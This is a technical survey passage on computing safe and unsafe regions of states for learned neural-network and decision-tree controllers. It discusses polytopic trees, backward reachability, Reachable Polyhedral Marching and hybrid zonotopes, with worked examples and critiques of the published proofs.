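Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, measured how much knowing the losing set helps when repairing a controller. Their controllers apply one fixed action in each of many small boxes, much as a decision tree does. Their program, ReachECO, follows an initial set forward in time until some states are about to become unsafe, then searches for other actions that would keep them safe. If there are none, it goes back a step and searches further ahead. A known losing set shortens the search because the program can immediately reject any action that leads into it.

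In a cruise control task, verification and repair took 163 seconds on average without a losing set. The time fell to 29 seconds when the program collected losing states along the way, 11 seconds with a partial set computed in advance, and 3 seconds with the exact set, which meant the program only had to look one step ahead. The repairs clustered along the boundary of the losing set, even when the program started with only the collision states. On a larger version of the task, ReachECO with the exact set changed about 8% of the controller's boxes, while a fine-tuning method given the same information changed 97%.

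ReachECO starts from a given initial set, and the losing states it finds along the way account for most of the time saved. Knowing the region near the failures seems to help most, so these results don't show that a complete map is necessary.

Repairing a controller can also make it fail from initial states where it used to succeed. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) therefore divides the initial states into successful and failed regions, counting a region as successful only if every state in it succeeds. The aim is to repair as many failed regions as possible while protecting the successful ones. This requires a label for each region, not just one verdict for the whole set.

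*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with obstacles that appear after deployment. Each controller comes with a barrier certificate, a function that is positive on all forbidden states and cannot become positive along a trajectory that starts in the initial set. When a new obstacle appears, the method draws a box around it and repairs the certificate only inside the box, along with the controller if necessary. It then checks that the old and new certificates fit together where trajectories cross the edge of the box. The method succeeded for all five new obstacles tested. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded it took 17.3 times as long on average. The repairs reduced reward by 16.2%.

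Regions can guide the original training too. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) first compute sets of states around a planned path from which suitable inputs lead safely to the target, then train a network to steer through these sets. The sets show that safe inputs exist but do not prove that the network chooses them, and the final guarantee is only statistical. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) makes the size of the region part of the training objective. The verified region is the set of states where an energy-like function is below some level. The training loss penalises high values of that function in a band around the initial region, which encourages the region to grow.

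### Sorting all initial states within T steps

The idea of sorting initial states is older than this work on learned controllers. Bemporad, Torrisi and Morari (2000), in *Optimization-Based Verification and Stability Characterization of Piecewise Affine and Hybrid Systems*, start from a bounded set of initial states, which can be as large as the user likes, and divide it into three parts:

- states that enter an invariant set around the origin within T steps, which they call asymptotically stable in T steps
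- states that enter a set of very large states within T steps, which they call unstable in T steps
- all other states, which they call non-classifiable in T steps

In the one-dimensional example, we can use the goal and the outside of the permitted set as the two targets. With T = 3, states with |x| ≤ 0.5 reach the goal, states with |x| > 0.65 leave the permitted set, and those in between are non-classifiable. One more step moves the limits to 0.55 and 0.625, which halves the width of the non-classifiable strips.

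Torrisi and Bemporad (2003), in *Reachability Analysis of Piecewise Affine Systems Using Polytopes*, outline the procedure. It computes forward reachable sets from the whole initial set, splits them along the cell boundaries, and follows each part until it lies inside a target or time runs out. All states in a part have passed through the same affine formulas, so the current state is an affine function of the initial state. The conditions for reaching the target are therefore linear inequalities on the initial state, which define the subset of initial states that reach it.

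In their case study, Torrisi and Bemporad answered a yes-or-no question about the cruise control of a Renault Clio, modelled with eight state variables and 150 regions. They proved that the car reaches any target speed between 30 and 70 km/h within ten seconds without exceeding the speed limit. The proof took about two and a half hours on a 650 MHz computer. For target speeds from 30 to 120 km/h, the procedure found a counterexample after seven minutes.

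Bemporad, Torrisi and Morari used both linear and mixed-integer linear programs for their classification. An algorithm that solves mixed-integer programs repeatedly can therefore produce the regions, contrary to the claim by Sadraddini and colleagues, who do not cite this work. Their claim is true of a single check, which returns one answer. In *Performance analysis of piecewise linear systems and model predictive control systems* (2000), Bemporad, Torrisi and Morari also applied their algorithm to model predictive controllers, to find the states from which the controller remains feasible and those from which the closed loop is stable.

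Even yes-or-no checks can build up a region. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) starts from a box where a mixed-integer program has confirmed the Lyapunov conditions. It then checks successive rings around the box until one fails. Using the largest verified box enlarges the set of states known to settle at the equilibrium. This set is an inner approximation, so it does not show which of the remaining states are unsafe.

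### The polytopic tree algorithm

Sadraddini and colleagues start from single states instead of a large set. Their method builds on *Sampling-based Polytopic Trees for Approximate Optimal Control of Piecewise Affine Systems* (Sadraddini and Tedrake, 2018), which designs a controller and finds the states from which it works. Because the controller was not yet known in that work, the optimisation needed binary variables to choose which piece of the plant applied at each step. With a fixed controller, a simulation determines the sequence of pieces, so the optimisation becomes a linear program with no binary variables.

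The algorithm maintains a collection of safe polytopes, which initially contains only the goal, and a collection of unsafe polytopes, which is initially empty. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random state x₀ from the permitted set, and draw again if it already lies in a labelled polytope.
2. Simulate the closed loop from x₀. At each step, record the affine cell Cₜ that contains xₜ and the formula x′ = Aₜx + bₜ that applies there. For a network, this means noting which units are active, and for a decision tree, which leaf the state reaches.
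3. Stop when the state enters a safe polytope, enters an unsafe polytope or leaves the permitted set. If none of these happens within T_max steps, discard the trajectory.
4. Solve a linear program that expands the points x₀, …, x_{T−1} into polytopes P₀, …, P_{T−1}, where T is the step at which the simulation stopped. The closed loop must map each polytope onto the next and the last one into the target, which is the labelled polytope that the simulation reached.
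5. Give all the new polytopes the label of the target. Link each to its successor, and the last one to the target.

The links form a tree in which every polytope leads to its parent and eventually to a root. The roots of the safe tree are the polytopes of the goal, while those of the unsafe tree lie outside the permitted set. The region outside that set is not convex, so the unsafe tree's target has to be one convex part of it, such as all states above a particular limit.

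The algorithm computes a cell only when a simulation passes through it, so it never lists all the cells. It is also an anytime algorithm, meaning a user can stop it at any point and keep the regions found so far.

#### The linear program

Each polytope has the form Pₜ = x̄ₜ + GₜP_b, where x̄ₜ is its centre and P_b is a fixed base polytope, normally the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ. The matrix Gₜ stretches and tilts the base. In the plane, Pₜ is a parallelogram, and the columns of Gₜ are half of its edges. The program is to maximise the trace of G₀, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, subject to

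- x̄₀ = x₀
- x̄ₜ₊₁ = Aₜx̄ₜ + bₜ and Gₜ₊₁ = AₜGₜ
- x̄ₜ + GₜP_b ⊆ Cₜ for t = 0, …, T − 1
- x̄_T + G_T P_b ⊆ P_target

The second line makes each polytope the exact image of the one before, so G₀ determines all the others once the centre is fixed. The third line keeps each polytope inside one cell. Without it, the image could split into more and more polytopes, as in exact forward reachability.

Linear constraints can express the condition that a polytope lies inside a cell. Suppose one of the cell's inequalities is aᵀx ≤ h. Over the polytope x̄ + G[−1, 1]ⁿ, the largest value of aᵀx is aᵀx̄ + Σⱼ|aᵀgⱼ|, where gⱼ is the j-th column of G. The polytope satisfies the inequality if and only if this value is at most h, and a few extra variables make the absolute values linear. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (Sadraddini and Tedrake, 2019) gives the corresponding exact condition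 for any base polytope.

The target may be an earlier polytope in the tree, for which the algorithm has a centre and a matrix but no list of inequalities. Containment in such a polytope is NP-complete in general. Sadraddini and Tedrake give a linear condition that is always sufficient, and also necessary if the columns of the target's matrix are linearly independent. When the condition is too strict, the new polytope is smaller than it could be, but its label is still correct.

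Unlike the program above, the published program minimises the objective, which is twice the trace of G₀. Sadraddini and colleagues add that the diagonal entries can be restricted to non-negative values, since reversing the sign of a column does not change the polytope. With this restriction, the minimum is zero and is achieved by a single point, so the objective has to be maximised, as in the 2018 paper. If the entries can have either sign, minimising works because the most negative trace describes the same polytope as the most positive one.

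A large trace does not guarantee a large volume. Within the diamond |x| + 2|y| ≤ 1, the trace is largest for the line segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which has no area. A rectangle with half-widths 0.5 and 0.25 has a smaller trace but covers half of the diamond. In the 2018 paper, Sadraddini and Tedrake avoid flat solutions like this segment by making G₀ triangular and requiring its diagonal entries to exceed a small positive number.

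A more consequential discrepancy is that the constraint x̄₀ = x₀ in the published program prevents the centres of the polytopes from shifting away from the simulated trajectory, although the text says they can. The text stresses that without this shift, the polytopes could be very small when even one point of the trajectory lies close to the edge of its cell.

#### One sample in the one-dimensional example

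Suppose the first sample is 0.53. Its trajectory passes through 0.46, 0.32 and 0.16 and enters the goal at 0.08. The states 0.53 and 0.46 are in the right-hand piece, where x′ = 2x − 0.6, and 0.32 and 0.16 are in the middle piece, where x′ = 0.5x. Along this sequence of pieces, x₁ = 2x₀ − 0.6 and x₄ = x₀ − 0.45.

To be in the right-hand piece, x₁ must be at least 0.4, so x₀ must be at least 0.5. To be in the goal, x₄ must be at most 0.1, so x₀ must be at most 0.55. The other constraints are no stricter. If the centre is free, the program therefore returns P₀ = [0.5, 0.55]. If the centre is fixed at 0.53, the polytope can extend only 0.02 to either side.

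| Step | Simulated state | Polytope with a free centre | Polytope with a fixed centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | [0.50, 0.55] | [0.51, 0.55] |
| 1 | 0.46 | [0.40, 0.50] | [0.42, 0.50] |
| 2 | 0.32 | [0.20, 0.40] | [0.24, 0.40] |
| 3 | 0.16 | [0.10, 0.20] | [0.12, 0.20] |
| 4 | 0.08 | [0.05, 0.10], inside the goal | [0.06, 0.10], inside the goal |

A fixed centre leaves gaps between the polytopes, but with a free centre they join up, and this one sample certifies all of [0.1, 0.55]. The difference grows near the edge of a piece. From a sample at 0.549, the fixed centre gives a first polytope only 0.002 wide, while the free centre gives [0.5, 0.55] again.

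The unsafe side works the same way. A sample at 0.7 moves to 0.8, then to 1.0, then leaves. With a free centre, the program labels everything from just above 0.65 to 1 as unsafe. After two samples, only the states between 0.55 and 0.65 remain unclassified to the right of the goal.

Later samples can need fewer steps because their trajectories only have to reach a region already in the tree. The trajectory from 0.59 takes seven steps to reach the goal but only three to reach [0.5, 0.55]. With T_max = 5, the algorithm would discard this state at the start of the run but could label it once [0.5, 0.55] is in the tree.

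#### Why the labels are correct

Every state in Pₜ lies in the same cell, so the closed loop maps them all into Pₜ₊₁ by the same formula. The same holds at each later step until the states reach the target. All states in the target share its label, so the new polytopes can take that label too. This is essentially the correctness theorem of Sadraddini and colleagues.

The theorem needs a small correction for decision trees. A tree's output can jump at the edge of a cell, and a polytope that touches this edge may contain states that belong to the neighbouring leaf, where a different formula applies. Shrinking each cell by a tiny margin would remove the problem. With a ReLU network, the two formulas agree at the edge if the plant is continuous.

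The theorem also covers only the discrete time steps. To include the states the plant passes through between steps, Sadraddini and colleagues stretch each polytope along the trajectory by adding xₜ₊₁ − xₜ as an extra column of Gₜ, which they present as an approximation.

### Does the algorithm eventually label everything?

Sadraddini and colleagues also state a completeness theorem, which says that, with probability one, no interior part of the safe or unsafe region remains unlabelled as the number of iterations grows. The proof assumes that the sampler can draw a state from any part of the permitted set that has positive volume, which is easy to arrange. It also assumes a single constant λ > 0 such that, for every state in the interior of either region, the program has a non-zero chance of returning a first polytope P₀ with a volume of at least λ. If some part of positive volume remained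 unlabelled forever, the sampler would eventually draw a state from it, and the labelled volume would grow by at least λ. A bounded set has room for only finitely many such increases.

The second assumption fails in the one-dimensional example. A polytope centred on a safe state at a distance ε below 0.6 cannot extend past 0.6, so its width is less than 2ε. Moving the centre away from this state does not help, because all states in P₀ must leave the right-hand piece at the same step as the sample, which limits the width to ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no λ works for every state.

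Sadraddini and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that there are finitely many cells and P₀ only has to fill some fraction of one. But P₀ has to pass through the same sequence of cells as the sample, and the example has infinitely many possible sequences with only three cells. Near 0.6, the polytopes added to the tree get smaller and smaller. If the outermost safe polytope is [0.5, 0.55], a sample at 0.57 adds [0.55, 0.575], and one at 0.58 then adds [0.575, 0.5875]. Each addition halves the remaining gap to 0.6, so no finite number of additions closes it.

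The proof also does not account for overlap between a new polytope and the existing ones. Even if the new polytope has volume λ, the labelled region may grow by much less. The problem is worse when the centre is free and nothing ties P₀ to the sample, because the program then depends only on the sequence of cells and the target. Suppose the states one step from the goal form a triangle within one cell. Every sample from this triangle gives the same program, so a deterministic solver returns the same parallelogram each time. A parallelogram inside a triangle covers at most half of it, so at least half of the triangle would stay unlabelled.

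Sadraddini and Tedrake avoided this in 2018 by shifting the centre a random distance from the sample. Another remedy, which neither paper mentions, would be to pick a random point p in the base polytope before solving the program and require x̄₀ + G₀p = x₀. This keeps the program linear, lets the centre move and ensures that P₀ contains the sample.

A weaker theorem still holds. For any fixed horizon T, there are only finitely many sequences of cells, so the states that reach the goal within T steps form finitely many polytopes. Suppose that, while the unlabelled part of this set has volume above some δ, each iteration has probability at least p of labelling at least v of new volume. Both p and v are positive but may depend on T and δ, so they can shrink towards the edge of the region. Then, with probability one, the unlabelled volume falls below δ after finitely many iterations. For large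 T, the set contains almost all of the safe region's volume, so the unlabelled volume of the safe region tends to zero. The same argument applies to the unsafe region.

Sadraddini and Tedrake's 2018 proof has a similar structure. It first covers the states that can reach the goal within T_max steps, then extends the result to multiples of T_max. They note that the proof gives no rate of convergence and that reasonable coverage can be very hard to achieve in practice.

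Sadraddini and Tedrake's experiments give some idea of the rate, though for controllers that the method itself designs. In one, which involved steering a bouncing ball to a certain height, the tree had 1,049 polytopes after 100 iterations. Of 500 random states, 416 could be steered to the goal in fewer than 80 steps, and the tree contained 359 of those (86%). They observed that the polytopes became small near the surface where the ball hits the ground. In a pushing task with six state variables, the tree was visibly lopsided after 473 iterations because the random samples were biased toward one direction.

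### The pendulum beside the wall

Sadraddini and colleagues tested their algorithm on the pendulum that balances next to a springy wall. The permitted set is |θ| ≤ 0.12 and |ω| ≤ 1, the goal is |θ| ≤ 0.05 and |ω| ≤ 0.5, and the torque is limited to 4 in either direction.

The algorithm could not verify the original controller, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the network was too large. It was instead run on decision trees of several depths, trained to imitate the network. The resulting maps look much alike, though the smallest tree, which has a depth of 2 and thus at most four different torques, has a slightly smaller safe region and a larger unsafe one. All the trees handle contact with the wall very well, since a constant torque is enough there. They do badly at negative angles with low velocities, where a few constant torques are not enough to bring the pendulum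 to the goal.

The algorithm could also verify small ReLU networks, such as one with four layers of two ReLUs each. Training these networks by reinforcement learning proved intractable, so Sadraddini and colleagues fitted them to the torques chosen by an existing model-based controller. The networks controlled the pendulum poorly, and their unsafe regions are larger on average than the trees'. This is weak evidence that trees make better controllers than networks of similar size, because the trees and networks were fitted to different controllers.

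The maps of the networks show why a yes-or-no answer may not be enough. Some maps have a thin unsafe strip at angles between 0.05 and 0.10, surrounded by a large safe region, so a very small disturbance could push the pendulum from a safe state into the strip. A set check on a box across the strip would return only one failing state.

Other maps contain a white area that the algorithm left unclassified. Sadraddini and colleagues found that the pendulum chattered there, repeatedly hitting the wall and bouncing off. These trajectories had neither reached the goal nor left the permitted set when the simulation ended.

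The algorithm solves one linear program per branch, and for the largest of these networks each took less than 0.1 seconds on average. At that rate, the linear programs in a run of 137 iterations, the longer of two that the paper illustrates, would take less than 14 seconds in total. But sampling slows down as more of the permitted set is classified. If only 1% is unclassified, the algorithm has to draw about 100 states to find an unclassified one, and it must compare each with all the labelled polytopes. Sadraddini and colleagues suggest search trees to speed this up.

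Sadraddini and colleagues consider it a major drawback that each polytope must stay within a single affine cell. A neural network's cells can be very small, so the polytopes must be small too and the tree must be dense. Full coverage takes at least one polytope per cell, and a closed loop of practical size may have 100,000 cells. Decision trees have far fewer cells, which reduces the problem. Sadraddini and colleagues hope that networks trained to be interpretable will have fewer and larger cells, and they point out that many applications only need the region around one planned trajectory. They also acknowledge that the method can't verify larger regions where the plant is nonlinear, because it is restricted to PWA systems. They say the method could scale to large problems, but their only test has two state variables and very small controllers.

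## Exact regions by working backwards from the goal

The polytopic tree fills in the safe region from random samples. Working backwards from the goal needs no samples and finds every state that reaches it within a given number of steps. We start with the goal and add all permitted states that the closed loop sends into it, then repeat this with the larger set. The same procedure gives the unsafe region if we start from the states outside the permitted set.

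Let f be the closed-loop map, X the permitted set and G the goal. The two recursions are

- S₀ = G and Sₖ₊₁ = G ∪ {x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ Sₖ}
- U₀ = all states outside X and Uₖ₊₁ = U₀ ∪ {x ∈ X, x ∉ G : f(x) ∈ Uₖ}

Sₖ contains exactly the states that reach the goal within k steps without leaving X, because a state outside the goal can reach it within k + 1 steps if and only if its successor can reach it within k. The second recursion excludes the goal because the specification places no requirements on what happens after the goal is reached.

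In the one-dimensional example, both sets are symmetric about zero, so a single number describes each:

| Steps | Safe up to | Unsafe beyond | Gap on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.625 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.575 | 0.6125 | 0.0375 |

The row for three steps matches the forward classification by Bemporad, Torrisi and Morari. After k steps the gap is 1.2/2ᵏ wide, or about 0.001 after ten steps, but it never closes. It always contains the trapped state 0.6 and states on both sides of 0.6 that need more than k steps.

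If a step adds no new states, no later step can add any, and the recursion has found the whole region. The recursion runs forever with the example's original permitted set, but if that set were [−0.5, 0.5], all of it would be safe after three steps and the recursion would stop.

### Preimages cell by cell

Each step of the recursion requires a preimage, the set of all states that f sends into a given target. Suppose that an affine cell is the set of x with Hx ≤ h, that the closed loop follows x′ = Ax + b there, and that the target is a polytope of states y with Fy ≤ g. Substituting Ax + b for y shows that the part of the preimage in this cell is the set of x with

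Hx ≤ h and FAx ≤ g − Fb.

This is again a polytope, and we obtain it by listing the two sets of inequalities together. We can check with a linear program whether it is empty. The full preimage is the union of these polytopes over all cells.

In the third step of the example, the target is [−0.4, 0.4]. In the right-hand cell, where 0.4 ≤ x ≤ 1, the condition −0.4 ≤ 2x − 0.6 ≤ 0.4 gives 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, so this cell contributes [0.4, 0.5]. The middle cell contributes all of [−0.4, 0.4], because halving keeps every state within the target, and the left-hand cell contributes [−0.5, −0.4].

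Working backwards is simpler here than working forwards because the preimage formula works for any A. To write down the inequalities of a forward image, we have to invert A. If A has no inverse, we have to eliminate variables from a system of inequalities, which can be slow.

The set outside X is a union of half-spaces, one for each inequality that defines X, and we can take the preimage of each separately. If the target consists of several polytopes, we have to combine every cell with every polytope, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the horizon. Taking the preimage of only the states that the last step added reduces the work. In the example, step three adds the states between 0.4 and 0.5, and their preimage is the states between 0.5 and 0.55, which are exactly the states that step four adds on that side.

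### Listing the cells layer by layer

This method needs the list of affine cells, which García Soto and Prabhakar build from the pieces of each layer. To find a layer's pieces, their algorithm starts with the whole space and goes through the units one at a time. Each unit cuts every existing piece into a part where the unit is active and a part where it is inactive, and the algorithm drops any empty part. In the two-unit example, the first unit cuts the line at −0.4. The second unit cuts the part above −0.4 at 0.4 and leaves the part below intact, which gives three pieces.

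The algorithm then composes the layers. It can group the compositions in any order, since (f∘g)∘h and f∘(g∘h) are the same function, but the order affects how much can run in parallel and how much must be redone when a layer changes. With four layers, it can compose the first two and the last two in parallel and then join the results. If retraining later changes only the fourth layer, the algorithm has to redo two of the three compositions. If it started from the last layer and added one earlier layer at a time, it would have to redo all three. For a network with L layers, the number of compositions to redo after a change to one layer is roughly proportional to log L in the balanced order and can be as high as L − 1 in the sequential order.

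Composing the layers takes almost all of the running time. For the random network with 12,787 pieces, García Soto and Prabhakar's program took 0.02 seconds on the separate layers and 138 seconds to compose them. A network of the same depth with 6,519 pieces took 18 seconds.

They use the list to prove stability and do not compute safe or unsafe regions. In their worked example, a controller with two hidden and two output units steers a linear plant with two state variables. The closed loop has eight pieces, and the matrix of each has a norm below 1, so every step brings the state closer to the origin. The backward recursion is unnecessary in such a case because all states converge to the origin.

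### Reachable Polyhedral Marching

The compositional algorithm produces the final list only when it finishes. Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), which Vincent and Schwager developed, finds finished cells one at a time by moving from each cell to its neighbours. It starts at any point inside a cell, evaluates the network there and records which units are active. It then repeats these steps:

1. Write down the inequalities of the current cell, one for each unit.
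2. Remove the redundant ones, meaning those that the others already imply. To test an inequality aᵀx ≤ b, a linear program maximises aᵀx subject to all the other inequalities. If the maximum is at most b, the inequality is redundant.
3. For each remaining inequality, find the activation pattern of the cell on the other side, and put it in a queue unless it is already known.
4. Take the next pattern from the queue.

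In the one-dimensional example, starting at x = 0 gives the middle cell, with x ≥ −0.4 from the first unit and x ≤ 0.4 from the second. Both inequalities are needed, so the cell has a neighbour on each side. Crossing x = 0.4 switches on the second unit and leads to the right-hand cell, where the inequalities are x ≥ −0.4 and x ≥ 0.4. The first is redundant, so the only neighbour is the middle cell.

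The second step takes most of the computation, with up to one linear program per unit. A quick test that encloses the cell in a box can find as many as 90% of the redundant inequalities without solving these programs.

The third step may require switching more than one unit, because a switch in an early layer can affect later layers. For example, if a unit has no bias and receives input only from units that are inactive in the current cell, its input is zero throughout the cell. It contributes no boundary there, but it may become active in the next cell. Vincent and Schwager proved that a unit can change only if its boundary coincides with the face being crossed or if its input is zero throughout the current cell. A single pass through the layers is therefore enough to find the new pattern.

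The cells cover the domain without gaps, so RPM eventually reaches all of them. With two state variables, the bound by Gaines and Bi allows at most four crossings per cell on average.

RPM computes the preimage of the target in each cell as soon as it finds the cell. For a horizon of T steps, it can either apply the backward recursion or treat T copies of the closed loop, placed end to end, as one network. In their first paper on the algorithm, Vincent and Schwager computed the forward and backward reachable sets of a learned pendulum model over 50 steps in 87 seconds on a laptop.

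This requires the whole closed loop to be a single ReLU network. That is less restrictive than it sounds, because many continuous PWA plants are easy to write with ReLUs. For the pendulum beside the wall, one formula covers both sides of θ = 0.1:

ω′ = 0.1θ + ω + 0.01u − 10 max(0, θ − 0.1).

The wall therefore adds one ReLU to the controller's ReLUs. Decision trees do not fit this scheme because their output is discontinuous, but their cells are easy to list directly.

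#### Stopping early

If the target is a set of bad outcomes, RPM can stop at the first cell whose preimage is not empty. Vincent and Schwager tested this on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 units. The tested property requires that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property concerns a single output of a single network, so the test involves no plant or closed loop. The table gives the times in seconds for four of the networks.

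| Network | Result | RPM | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,7 | Violated | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| 1,8 | Violated | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| 3,8 | Holds | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
| 5,6 | Holds | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

The face-lattice method also computes exact sets, but it works layer by layer and gives no result until it finishes. Reluplex and Marabou only decide whether the property holds. RPM was more than 500 times faster than the face-lattice method when the property failed, but about half as fast when it held, because it then has to examine every cell.

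The early stop therefore helps with the yes-or-no question. To compute a complete region, RPM has to go through all the relevant cells, and the layer-by-layer method did this faster on these networks. But RPM is an anytime algorithm, like the polytopic tree, and it needs less memory because it can move each finished cell to disk and keep only the activation pattern in memory.

#### A shortcut for continuous bijections

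RPM can skip most cells if the closed loop is a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse. The preimage of a connected set is then connected, so the search can start from one cell that intersects the preimage and expand only to the neighbours of cells that intersect it.

Vincent and Schwager use a known test that computes, for each r from 1 to n, the determinant of the top left r × r block of every cell's matrix. If, for each r, this determinant has the same nonzero sign in every cell, the map is a homeomorphism. Only the one-step map needs to be tested, because composing a homeomorphism with itself gives another homeomorphism.

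In the one-dimensional example, the matrices are the slopes 2, 0.5 and 2. All are positive, so the map passes the test. A more aggressive controller, u = −2.5x within the same limits, would change the middle slope to −0.5, and the map would fail. The preimage of [0.05, 0.1] would then be three separate intervals, [−0.275, −0.25], [−0.2, −0.1] and [0.325, 0.35], and a search that only moved between neighbouring parts of the preimage could find one interval and miss the others.

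Reach-avoid specifications need a further check. Even if the preimage is connected, part of it may lie outside the permitted set, so the part inside can be in several pieces. A search that starts in one piece would still label states correctly, but it would miss the other pieces.

### Regions computed with RPM

Vincent and Schwager compute regions of attraction, which are sets of states that converge to a stable fixed point. A fixed point is a state that the closed loop maps to itself. They find the fixed points by solving x = Ax + b in every cell and keeping the solutions that lie inside the cell. A fixed point is stable if all eigenvalues of A have magnitude below 1. In the one-dimensional example, this gives a stable fixed point at 0 and unstable ones at 0.6 and −0.6, which are the trapped states. They construct a small polytope that surrounds the stable point and that the closed loop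 never leaves, and use it as the goal of the backward recursion. The result corresponds to the safe region, but they do not compute the unsafe region.

Their first example is a learned model of the van der Pol oscillator, run backwards in time so that trajectories spiral inwards from a closed curve. The network has 248 cells and two hidden layers of 20 units. Ten copies placed end to end have 33,946 cells, but the network passed the homeomorphism test, so RPM had to explore only 2,735 of them. This cut the computation from 16 minutes to 1 minute on a 2013 laptop. As the horizon increased from 5 to 30 steps, the region grew towards the closed curve, which is the true boundary.

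A second example uses a learned pendulum model with 217 cells. It finds the states outside the model's losing set, from which some sequence of permitted torques keeps the pendulum within the model's domain forever. The recursion starts with the whole domain and removes states that no permitted torque can keep inside. The set stopped changing after 61 steps and 10 hours, when it consisted of 958 polytopes in three separate parts.

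The largest example is the aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera. One network predicts the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, another chooses the rudder angle from the image, and a third predicts the next state. Together they form a single network with 93,298 cells, covering positions within 5 metres of the centreline and heading errors within 15 degrees. Listing the cells took 44 hours, or about 1.7 seconds per cell, compared with about 0.03 seconds for the ten-step oscillator. The two ran on different computers, but the image networks probably account for much of the difference, since RPM needs up to one linear program per unit for each cell.

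The 51-step regions of attraction consist of 13,805 polytopes. To keep the computation manageable, Vincent and Schwager worked back one step at a time, used the homeomorphism shortcut and merged polytopes after every step. They found one unstable fixed point and two stable ones, each with its own region of attraction. At most one of the stable points can be the intended state (on the centreline with no heading error), so the aircraft can settle somewhere else. Checks on a few small initial sets might have missed this.

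All three examples have very few variables. The oscillator and the aircraft have two each, and the pendulum has three if we count the torque. The computed regions are also exact only for the learned models. The aircraft's camera images came from a flight simulator, and the analysis does not bound the error of the network that imitates them.

### Hybrid zonotopes

The methods described so far store a region as an explicit list of polytopes. A hybrid zonotope stores it as one formula instead. The simplest version, a zonotope, consists of all points x = c + Gξ with every entry of ξ between −1 and 1, like the polytopes in the tree with their centre c and matrix G. Adding linear equations that ξ must satisfy makes it possible to describe any polytope. A hybrid zonotope also has binary variables:

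x = c + Gξ + Eδ, subject to Pξ + Qδ = r,

where each entry of δ is either −1 or 1. If we fix all the binaries, what remains is one polytope or nothing. With m binaries, the formula can therefore describe a union of up to 2ᵐ polytopes. In the one-dimensional example, x = 0.2ξ + 0.8δ describes both halves of the unsafe region at once. It gives [0.6, 1] for δ = 1 and [−1, −0.6] for δ = −1, which also includes the two trapped points at the ends.

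*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) derives such a formula for the exact preimage under a linear plant and a ReLU controller. As in a set check, one binary variable per ReLU indicates whether the unit is active. Linear equations connect the layers. The result is a hybrid zonotope that contains exactly the pairs (x, u) in which u is the controller's output for x.

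The preimage of a target is the set of x for which the pair (x, u) belongs to the controller's graph and Ax + Bu lies in the target. Its formula can be written down without search or optimisation, by combining the controller's equations with the target's and adding the condition that Ax + Bu equals a point of the target. In the one-dimensional example, every point of the goal has the form 0.1ξ, so the added equation is 2x + u = 0.1ξ.

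To go back another step, the method uses the preimage as the new target. The number of binaries is again NT for N units and T steps, and the numbers of other variables and equations also grow linearly. The earlier method in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) computed exact forward sets by splitting the set at each unit that could switch and rejoining the two halves, which doubled the number of binaries and added one. Twelve such units would need 4,095 binaries with the 2022 method but only 12 with the later one.

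Zhang and colleagues tested their formula on a pendulum model from the first RPM paper, using a network with 12 units. They computed the backward reachable sets for 1 to 50 steps in 0.891 seconds. RPM took 69.844 seconds on the same problem and gave the same sets.

This comparison favours the formula because RPM does more work, returning polytopes that we can plot or measure. The formula for five steps has 60 binary variables, which give about 10¹⁸ combinations. Only 31 of these satisfy the equations, and each gives one polytope, but the formula does not show which 31 they are.

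### Can mixed-integer methods compute regions?

Mixed-integer methods can yield regions, contrary to the claim by Sadraddini and colleagues. The repeated programs of Bemporad, Torrisi and Morari already show this, and hybrid zonotopes show it more directly because their binary variables describe a region exactly. The constraints are essentially those of the mixed-integer program for a set check, with x₀ allowed to lie anywhere in the permitted set. The hybrid zonotope is the set of all states that satisfy these constraints, whereas a solver would return only one.

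Answering most questions about this set still requires a MILP. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues analysed a point mass whose acceleration is set by a controller with 15 ReLUs, plus two that limit its output. They asked whether any trajectory from a given initial set could enter a forbidden box within five steps. Writing down the five backward sets of the box took 0.007 seconds. Proving that none of them overlaps the initial set took five MILPs and 0.560 seconds, 80 times as long. The last MILP had 85 binaries, as many as a direct set check would need with one binary per unit at every step.

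An explicit list takes longer to compute but is easier to use afterwards:

| Task | Explicit list of polytopes | Hybrid zonotope |
|---|---|---|
| Test one state | Check the inequalities of the polytopes | Simulate the closed loop, which needs no formula |
| Find a state in the region, or prove that it is empty | Read it off the list | Solve a MILP |
| Test whether the region overlaps an initial set | Solve one linear program per polytope | Solve a MILP |
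| Draw the region or measure its volume | Go through the polytopes | Find the polytopes first |
| Go back one more step | Combine every polytope with every cell | Add one binary per unit |

We can also turn the formula into a list of polytopes by solving MILPs repeatedly. The first solution includes values for all the binaries, and fixing these gives one polytope. We then add a constraint that rules out this combination and solve again, until no solution remains. For the five-step pendulum set, this would take 32 runs, 31 to find the polytopes and one to show that there are no more. The method is slow when there are many polytopes or each run takes a long time.

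Both forms are still limited to a finite horizon. In the one-dimensional example, the formula and the list both leave a gap around 0.6 for any fixed number of steps.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network keeps a memory from one step to the next, so the next state depends on this memory as well as on x. The basic recursion no longer works because the same x may enter the target with one memory and miss it with another.

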